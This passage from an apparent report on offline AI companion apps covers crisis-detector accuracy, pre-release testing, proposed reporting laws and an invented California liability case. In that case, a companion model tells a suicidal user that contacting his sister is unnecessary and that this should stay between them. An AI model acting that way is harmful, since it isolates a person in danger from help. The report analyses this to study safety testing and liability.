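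The share of correct alerts depends heavily on who uses the app. If companion users were ten times as likely as ChatGPT's to show such signs, which is possible for people who want someone to confide in, 58% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The number of false alarms also depends on what the 1% error rate counts. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless *messages*, a user who sent 100 in a week would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

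Whether 12% precision is good enough depends on how the companion responds to an alert. There are about 7.4 false alerts for every true one, so a response does more good than harm only if its average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times its average harm to a person flagged by mistake. A gentle question and a call button easily meet that test, because a user flagged by mistake loses a few seconds and may feel slightly foolish, while someone in danger might call.

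If the response were a police visit, officers would go to about 1,000 people a week who had shown no sign of planning suicide, and some of those visits would end in terror, handcuffs or a forced stay in hospital. The visits would also save fewer lives than the figure of 135 suggests, because most of those people would have survived the week anyway. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

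Since a gentle offer does little harm, an app maker can choose a more sensitive setting. A detector that caught 97% of people at risk but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would find about ten more people each week, but it would also lead to about 4,000 more mistaken offers. At some point users will start dismissing the message unread, and only testing can show where that happens.

### What small detectors achieve

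The share of a crisis filter's alerts that are correct depends on how common crises are among its users, as well as on its accuracy. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity for a filter from the health company Verily, measured on Verily's own test set. Roughly half of the 1,800 test messages described a crisis. If only 0.15% of users were at risk, about five out of six alerts from a filter with the same accuracy would be false.

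In a random sample of 600 real conversations with Ash, Stamatis and colleagues' AI judge flagged 11, including all six that clinicians linked to suicide or self-harm. More than half of its alerts were right because one conversation in a hundred involved those subjects. If they were rarer, a larger share of the same judge's alerts would be false. The judge was also not a small detector running on a phone, so this result doesn't show how well one would perform.

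Detectors that do fit on a phone have done much worse. *Menta*, which has 4 billion parameters and needs about 3 gigabytes of an iPhone's memory, was 60% accurate at telling posts about suicidal thoughts from posts about depression. It was 51% accurate at judging whether a Reddit user showed any sign of suicide risk. About 78% of those users did, so a program that answered "at risk" every time would have been about 78% accurate. Menta was trained to do equally well on common and rare categories, which can lower plain accuracy, but two models with 13 billion parameters scored 73% and 87% on the same task.

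Bigger models and hand-written rules don't guarantee fewer false alarms. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports false crisis alarm rates of 48.1% for a layer of clinician-led rules and 28.4% for a judge model with 70 billion parameters. The 90% and 99% in the worked example are therefore optimistic for a home device, and an app maker should measure its own detector before relying on either number.

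### A test before release

The test should use the complete program, with the model file, character and settings that users will actually have. It needs to cover:

- **Long chats.** Some should reach the crisis only after twenty or more exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its safeguards had broken down in long conversations, and that a filter had sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.
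- **Role-play.** At least one character should be possessive, and another should have instructions never to leave the role.
- **Every language the app advertises.** In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a model working on English translations found 16 of 18 high-risk calls, while one working on the Arabic found 12. With so few calls the gap could be chance, so testers need larger samples than that.
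- **Compressed versions.** Testers should run each file the app recommends, since a good result for the original may not hold for a smaller copy.
- **Ordinary conversation.** Horror stories, grief, song lyrics and bad jokes will show how often the crisis screen appears by mistake.
- **The buttons.** With the network off and the model stopped, the call button and the safety plan should still open.

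Another model can grade most replies if testers ask it narrow questions. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, the AI judge wrongly flagged a crisis resource as missing from 55 of 65 replies that contained one. When the same model was asked only whether those 55 replies included a recognised resource, it answered correctly for 54. A clinician should still read every reply the grader fails and a sample of those it passes.

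If a companion fails in a proportion *p* of crisis conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent ones without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A companion with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 conversations in a test about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers who see no failures in 300 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

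All 300 conversations have to involve a crisis. Stamatis and colleagues found no missed crisis in 600 random conversations and correctly put the upper limit on missed crises at 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm, and catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39% among the people who need help.

The conversations must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of one message do not qualify. A set of 300 spread across five languages gives a limit for the mixture but little information about any one language. After fixing a fault, testers should write new conversations, because the fix may work only on the old ones. Even a true rate of 1% would leave one or two bad conversations a week among the example's 150 users, if each had one crisis conversation.

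### Should the program report its user?

After reading about a death, a legislator may want more than a button for calling help. A law could require local software to alert the police or a crisis service whenever it detects a suicidal user. The best argument for such a law is that no voluntary feature will help someone who has already begun an attempt and can't call anyone.

Such a law would require offline programs to do more than the big hosted services do voluntarily. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that referred suicidal users to the police, and OpenAI had said it refrained out of respect for their privacy. Hosted companies can have staff check alerts first, though this is difficult. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up. An offline program has no reviewers,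 so the police would receive all 1,135 weekly alerts unchecked. Alerts from disconnected devices would arrive only when the user next went online, perhaps days after the crisis.

Privacy is a stronger objection to a detector that reports conversations than to one that tells only the user. Once every device has software that reads private conversations and reports them, a government can change what the software looks for. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud service, and it dropped the plan the following year. Apple's system would have compared pictures with a list, whereas a suicide detector has to interpret what somebody meant. In the US, forcing software to search conversations for the police might also count as a government search, which ordinarily requires a warrant.

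Anyone could also rebuild an open-source program without the reporting code and share that copy with everyone else. Most users never change a default, as supporters of reporting can fairly point out, and hardly anyone has a reason to remove a call button. But a user who fears a police visit has a strong reason to look for a version without reporting, and that version might also lack the detector, the safety plan and the call button.

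Together, these objections outweigh the benefit of a reporting law, which might occasionally save someone. A legislature could instead require every companion app to let users choose a trusted contact before the first conversation, and to display a plain statement of what the program will and won't send.

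## Proving a claim and dividing the loss: a worked case

If an offline companion has no crisis response, or its response fails, the only record of what happened may be on the user's device. An invented case shows what a family could do with that record.

Daniel, 34, lives in California and buys an offline companion app for his laptop. The app maker included a romance fine-tune that an anonymous volunteer had made from a large company's open-weight model. After two months of nightly conversations with a character called Iris, Daniel writes that he wants to die and is thinking of calling his sister, Rosa. The model stays in character and replies that Rosa would only panic, and that this should stay between the two of them. The app shows no crisis screen, and Daniel dies by suicide that night. Through her mother, his eight-year-old daughter sues the app maker and the company that developed the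 original model, but nobody can trace the volunteer.

### Recovering the conversation

What the daughter can prove depends heavily on what the program saved. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, typed ten scripted prompts into each of three popular programs for running models, shut the computers down and searched their disks:

- LM Studio had kept every prompt and reply, with the times, the model's name and the settings.
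- Ollama had kept every prompt typed at its command line, but none of the replies.
- llama.cpp, in its interactive mode, had left nothing on the disk.

Daniel's case depends on the companion's replies, which a record like Ollama's would omit. Many add-on chat programs keep their own databases, and examiners can sometimes recover deleted messages from those. Murtuza tested Windows and Linux computers, not phones, and assumed that the owner had not encrypted the whole disk. Modern phones and many laptops encrypt their storage, so the family may need Daniel's passcode before an examiner can read anything.

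The family should not scroll through the app, because that can change the files. If the program is still open, they should leave it running until an examiner arrives, since the computer's memory may hold text that the program never saved. The examiner then copies the memory and the disk, calculates a hash of each copy (a value that changes if anyone alters the data), and records everyone who handles them.

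A complete log can also help the defence if it shows debts, a divorce or despair that began long before Daniel bought the app. OpenAI made a similar argument when it pointed to the earlier suicidal thoughts of the Raines' son.

### Identifying the model and replaying the night

The hash of the model file can show exactly which published version Daniel had. If no published copy survives, the file usually records the model's type and compression level. Murtuza also found that LM Studio's folder names keep the publisher's name even when the user renames the file.

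The expert also needs the settings, including the text describing Iris and how much randomness the program allowed. The model's input may have differed from what Daniel saw on the screen, because programs add hidden instructions and drop old messages when a conversation grows too long. The daughter's lawyers should therefore demand the app's code so that the expert can reconstruct that input.

With all this in place, the expert can replay the conversation up to Daniel's last message and generate the next reply. It will rarely match the original word for word, since the program chooses words partly at random. A single replay proves little either way, so the expert generates 200 replies from each of three set-ups. Suppose the results are:

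| Set-up | Replies that discourage Daniel from telling Rosa |
|---|---|
| The app as sold | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| The developer's original model as Iris | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| The app with clinicians' guidance added | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The app maker could no longer call the reply a freak result. The developer would have a good argument that most of the fault came from the fine-tuning. The daughter could point to the last row as a safer design that the app maker could have added cheaply.

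### Would a better reply have saved him?

The replay shows that Daniel would probably have received a different answer, but the daughter must also show that he would probably have lived. According to a tentative California ruling published by rulings.law (2024), an expert must explain why the facts make it more probable than not that the careless act caused the death, not merely assert that it did.

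A claim based only on the missing crisis number would be weak, because many people who see a number don't use it. Daniel's message is much better evidence, since it shows he was already considering calling someone he trusted. His phone might show that he opened Rosa's contact page and closed it after the reply, and Rosa could testify that she was awake and would have come.

Even then, the combined probability can fall below 50%. Suppose there was a 70% chance that Daniel would have rung Rosa after a better reply, and a 70% chance that her help would have kept him alive. The chance of both is only 49%. The daughter's expert should add the chance that he would have survived another way. If he had a 20% chance of getting through the night without ringing, that adds 6 percentage points (30% × 20%) and brings the total to 55%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and jurors are unlikely to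 do the calculation themselves, but a defence expert may well present it to them.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

The app maker will next argue, as Amazon did in *Scott*, that the suicide was a superseding cause and frees it from responsibility. Courts once accepted this argument almost automatically. California began to limit it in the California Court of Appeal's *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow and her children alleged that threats and public humiliation had driven Justin Tate to suicide. The court distinguished between kinds of wrongdoing:

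- **Carelessness.** The defendant is liable if it caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the person could still have decided against suicide, the defendant is not liable.
- **Deliberate cruelty.** Someone who intends to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if nobody could have foreseen it.
- **A special duty.** A hospital that must guard a patient against self-harm can't escape liability because the patient acted voluntarily.

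The court left open whether a careless defendant is liable for a voluntary suicide it could have foreseen. In *Green v. Healthcare Services, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal largely answered yes. Jeffrey Green died at an addiction treatment centre hours after handing staff a note that mentioned being suicidal. The centre wanted the jury to consider his suicide as a superseding cause. The Court of Appeal held that a foreseeable suicide can't excuse a defendant whose carelessness was failing to guard against it.

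*Green* helps Daniel's daughter, but the centre's staff had met Green and assessed him, while the app maker knew nothing about Daniel. The centre also argued too late that it owed no duty without a special relationship, so the court never ruled on that point. *Scott*, the Amazon case, is closer on its facts because it concerned a seller and its customers. Washington had followed a rule like *Tate*'s since 1930, when a widow lost her claim over her husband's suicide after a taxi injured him. Whitener held that the old rule did not defeat claims that Amazon had known about the risk before the sales. A California court need not follow that decision, and many states still apply the old rule.

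The daughter could argue in the alternative that Daniel acted on an uncontrollable impulse. His message about ringing Rosa makes that harder to prove because it suggests that he could still choose, although the same message helps her show that a better reply would have saved him.

### Daniel's own fault

Jurors can reduce an award if the person who died was partly at fault. *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires the defendant to prove that the person was careless and that this was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury in *Green* put 65% of the fault on the treatment centre and 35% on Green, so a 10% share for Daniel may be too low.

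If Daniel acted on an impulse he couldn't control, he should bear no share of the loss. The court in *Tate* thought it would be anomalous to blame someone for involuntary conduct the defendants had caused. Otherwise, jurors should look mainly at choices he made when he was well, such as ignoring a clear warning. Reducing the award because he was suicidal would blame him for the danger the app maker should have prepared for.

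### Working out the money

Suppose the jury awards the daughter $800,000 for economic loss, mainly the financial support her father would have given her, and $1.2 million for non-economic loss, such as the loss of his companionship and guidance. It can't add anything for Daniel's own suffering before he died. California allowed such awards for a few years, but the rule expired at the end of 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). A bill to extend it, the California Legislature's *CA SB29*, was on the inactive file in August 2026.

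The jury assigns 40% of the fault to the app maker, 40% to the fine-tuner, 10% to the developer and 10% to Daniel. In a negligence case, California treats the two kinds of loss differently:

- Each defendant at fault can have to pay all the economic loss that remains after Daniel's 10%, which is $720,000.
- Each defendant pays only its own share of the non-economic loss, under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, which voters adopted in 1986 as Proposition 51.

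The daughter can therefore collect $720,000 in economic loss, plus $480,000 from the app maker and $120,000 from the developer. She can't collect the fine-tuner's $480,000, because courts can't shift that share to the remaining defendants. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). If the app maker is bankrupt too, the developer owes $840,000 despite having only 10% of the fault.

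To shift blame to the fine-tuner, an absent volunteer, the app maker must prove that the fine-tuner was at fault and that this fault was a substantial factor in the death. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017) sets out that burden for product cases, and negligence cases have a similar rule. If the app maker fails to prove this and the jury assigns it the fine-tuner's 40% share of fault as well, the daughter can collect $1.8 million.

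### When the defendants supplied one product

Strict product liability could produce the same $1.8 million without changing anyone's share. In the California Court of Appeal's *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), Shawn Wimberly crashed when his mountain bike's fork broke. Derby's manufacturer had substituted a different kind of tube and welded it badly, and Derby had sold the forks without testing them. Derby wanted the jury to put the fault on the manufacturer, which would have spared Derby from paying for non-economic loss. The court refused because a business that is strictly liable for a defective product can't reduce what it owes by blaming others in the product's supply chain.

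An app maker that built an untested fine-tune into its product is in much the same position as Derby.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Proposition 51 applies | One product's chain of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, after Daniel's 10% | $720,000 | Collected | Collected |
| App maker's non-economic share | $480,000 | Collected | Collected |
| Developer's non-economic share | $120,000 | Collected | Collected |
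| Fine-tuner's non-economic share | $480,000 | Lost | Collected from the app maker |
| **Total the daughter can collect** | | **$1,320,000** | **$1,800,000** |

Daniel's 10% is still deducted under either rule. The larger total is also available only if the court treats the app and its model as a product, a question *Garcia* did not finally settle. The app maker might add that *Wimberly* describes the chain as consisting of businesses, which would exclude an unpaid volunteer. A court should hesitate to accept this argument, because the app maker chose the volunteer's model and charged money for it.

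The developer could also owe the whole $1.8 million if its original model was already defective, because California gives component makers no blanket immunity (Chase, 2013, *Looking for component part liability in defective products*).

The result could differ if Daniel had bought a general chat program and downloaded the fine-tune himself, because the program and the model would then look like separate products. The California Court of Appeal's *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), an asbestos case, requires courts to divide non-economic loss between separate products even under strict liability. The app maker would owe only its own $480,000 share of that loss. The daughter would have to recover the fine-tuner's share from the developer, and might not be able to.

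A settlement with one company also reduces what another owes. Wimberly had already accepted $135,000 from the manufacturer, and the court deducted all of it from what Derby owed. If the developer settled with Daniel's daughter for $200,000, the app maker would owe $1.6 million under the chain rule.

A defendant who deliberately does wrong loses the protection of Proposition 51. HarrisMartin's *Prop 51 Does Not Eliminate Joint and Several Liability for Noneconomic Damages* (2019) reports an appeal ruling that made an intentional wrongdoer liable for all the non-economic loss in an asbestos case. An app maker that hid terrible crisis test results from its customers might face the same result.

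Other states can be much less generous. Arizona makes each defendant pay only its own share even under strict product liability, as Heald explains in the Arizona Law Review. There, the daughter would collect $800,000 from the app maker and $200,000 from the developer.

### Changing the facts

If Daniel had been 15 and his parents sued, most of their loss would be non-economic, because parents rarely depend on a child's income. They could not collect a missing defendant's share of that non-economic loss. If the jury awarded $100,000 in economic and $1.9 million in non-economic loss, with the same shares of fault, the parents would collect $1.04 million under Proposition 51, which is $280,000 less than in the adult case with the same total award. However, jurors would compare Daniel's conduct with that of other children his age, which should reduce his share of the fault.

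If a hobbyist gave the app away, strict liability might not apply. The daughter would then have to prove negligence, and Proposition 51 would limit what she could collect. If the hobbyist had no money, the daughter could collect only the developer's $840,000.

**A user who removed the safeguard.** Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), jurors reduce the award if the user carelessly modified the product. If they assign 50% of the fault to Daniel, 20% each to the app maker and fine-tuner, and 10% to the developer, the daughter collects $760,000 under Proposition 51. The date of the change matters, because switching off a crisis screen months earlier to write horror stories is different from doing so in despair. If Daniel removed a safeguard that would have caught the message, the app maker may also argue that its design did not cause his death.

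Now suppose the user's sister, Rosa, runs the companion on her home server. In *Cotten v. Wilson*, the Tennessee Supreme Court rejected a claim against someone who had left a dangerous item unsecured at home during a guest's stay, because the evidence did not show that the guest's suicide was reasonably foreseeable. Rosa could make a similar argument if she never read the logs. If she read her brother's message that night, she could foresee the danger, but his daughter would still have to show that one adult sibling owed the other a duty to act. The app maker has a reason to blame Rosa even if nobody sues her. If the jury moved 20 percentage points of fault from the app maker to Rosa, the app maker's share of the non-economic damages would fall by $240,000, and the daughter could recover that sum only from Rosa.

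### When nobody can pay

If a penniless hobbyist made the app, nobody can find the fine-tuner, and the developer's original model was sound, the daughter could win her case but collect nothing.

Daniel's own life insurance might help, since it pays regardless of who was at fault. But many policies exclude suicide for the first two years. In *Searle v. Allstate* (1985), the California Supreme Court considered a $50,000 policy that was about ten months old when the holder died. It held that his widow could not avoid the exclusion by showing that he had acted on an irresistible impulse, although that argument can save a negligence claim under *Tate*.

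Legislatures could require anyone who sells a companion app to carry liability insurance and have app stores check for it. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for crisis-test results before setting a price. But some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, so lawmakers would first have to find out whether sellers can buy this insurance. Volunteers who give models away would probably ignore the requirement.

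A cheaper reform would divide a missing defendant's share among everyone else at fault, as some states do. In the original case, the fine-tuner's $480,000 would fall on the app maker ($320,000), the developer ($80,000) and the daughter, who would bear Daniel's portion ($80,000). She would collect $1.72 million instead of $1.32 million, at no cost to taxpayers. This works only if at least one defendant can pay.

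A compensation fund could cover the remaining cases. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

A fund that paid for every suicide by a companion user would cover many deaths that the companion did nothing to cause, but few families could use it if it required the proof that Daniel's daughter needs in court. A workable compromise is to pay a fixed amount when an independent examiner confirms from the device that the companion encouraged suicide or discouraged the user from seeking help. Twenty $250,000 payments a year would cost $5 million, or 50 cents on each of ten million paid downloads, before administrative costs. The fund should also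 be able to sue anyone it later identifies, so that staying anonymous doesn't become a way to avoid paying.
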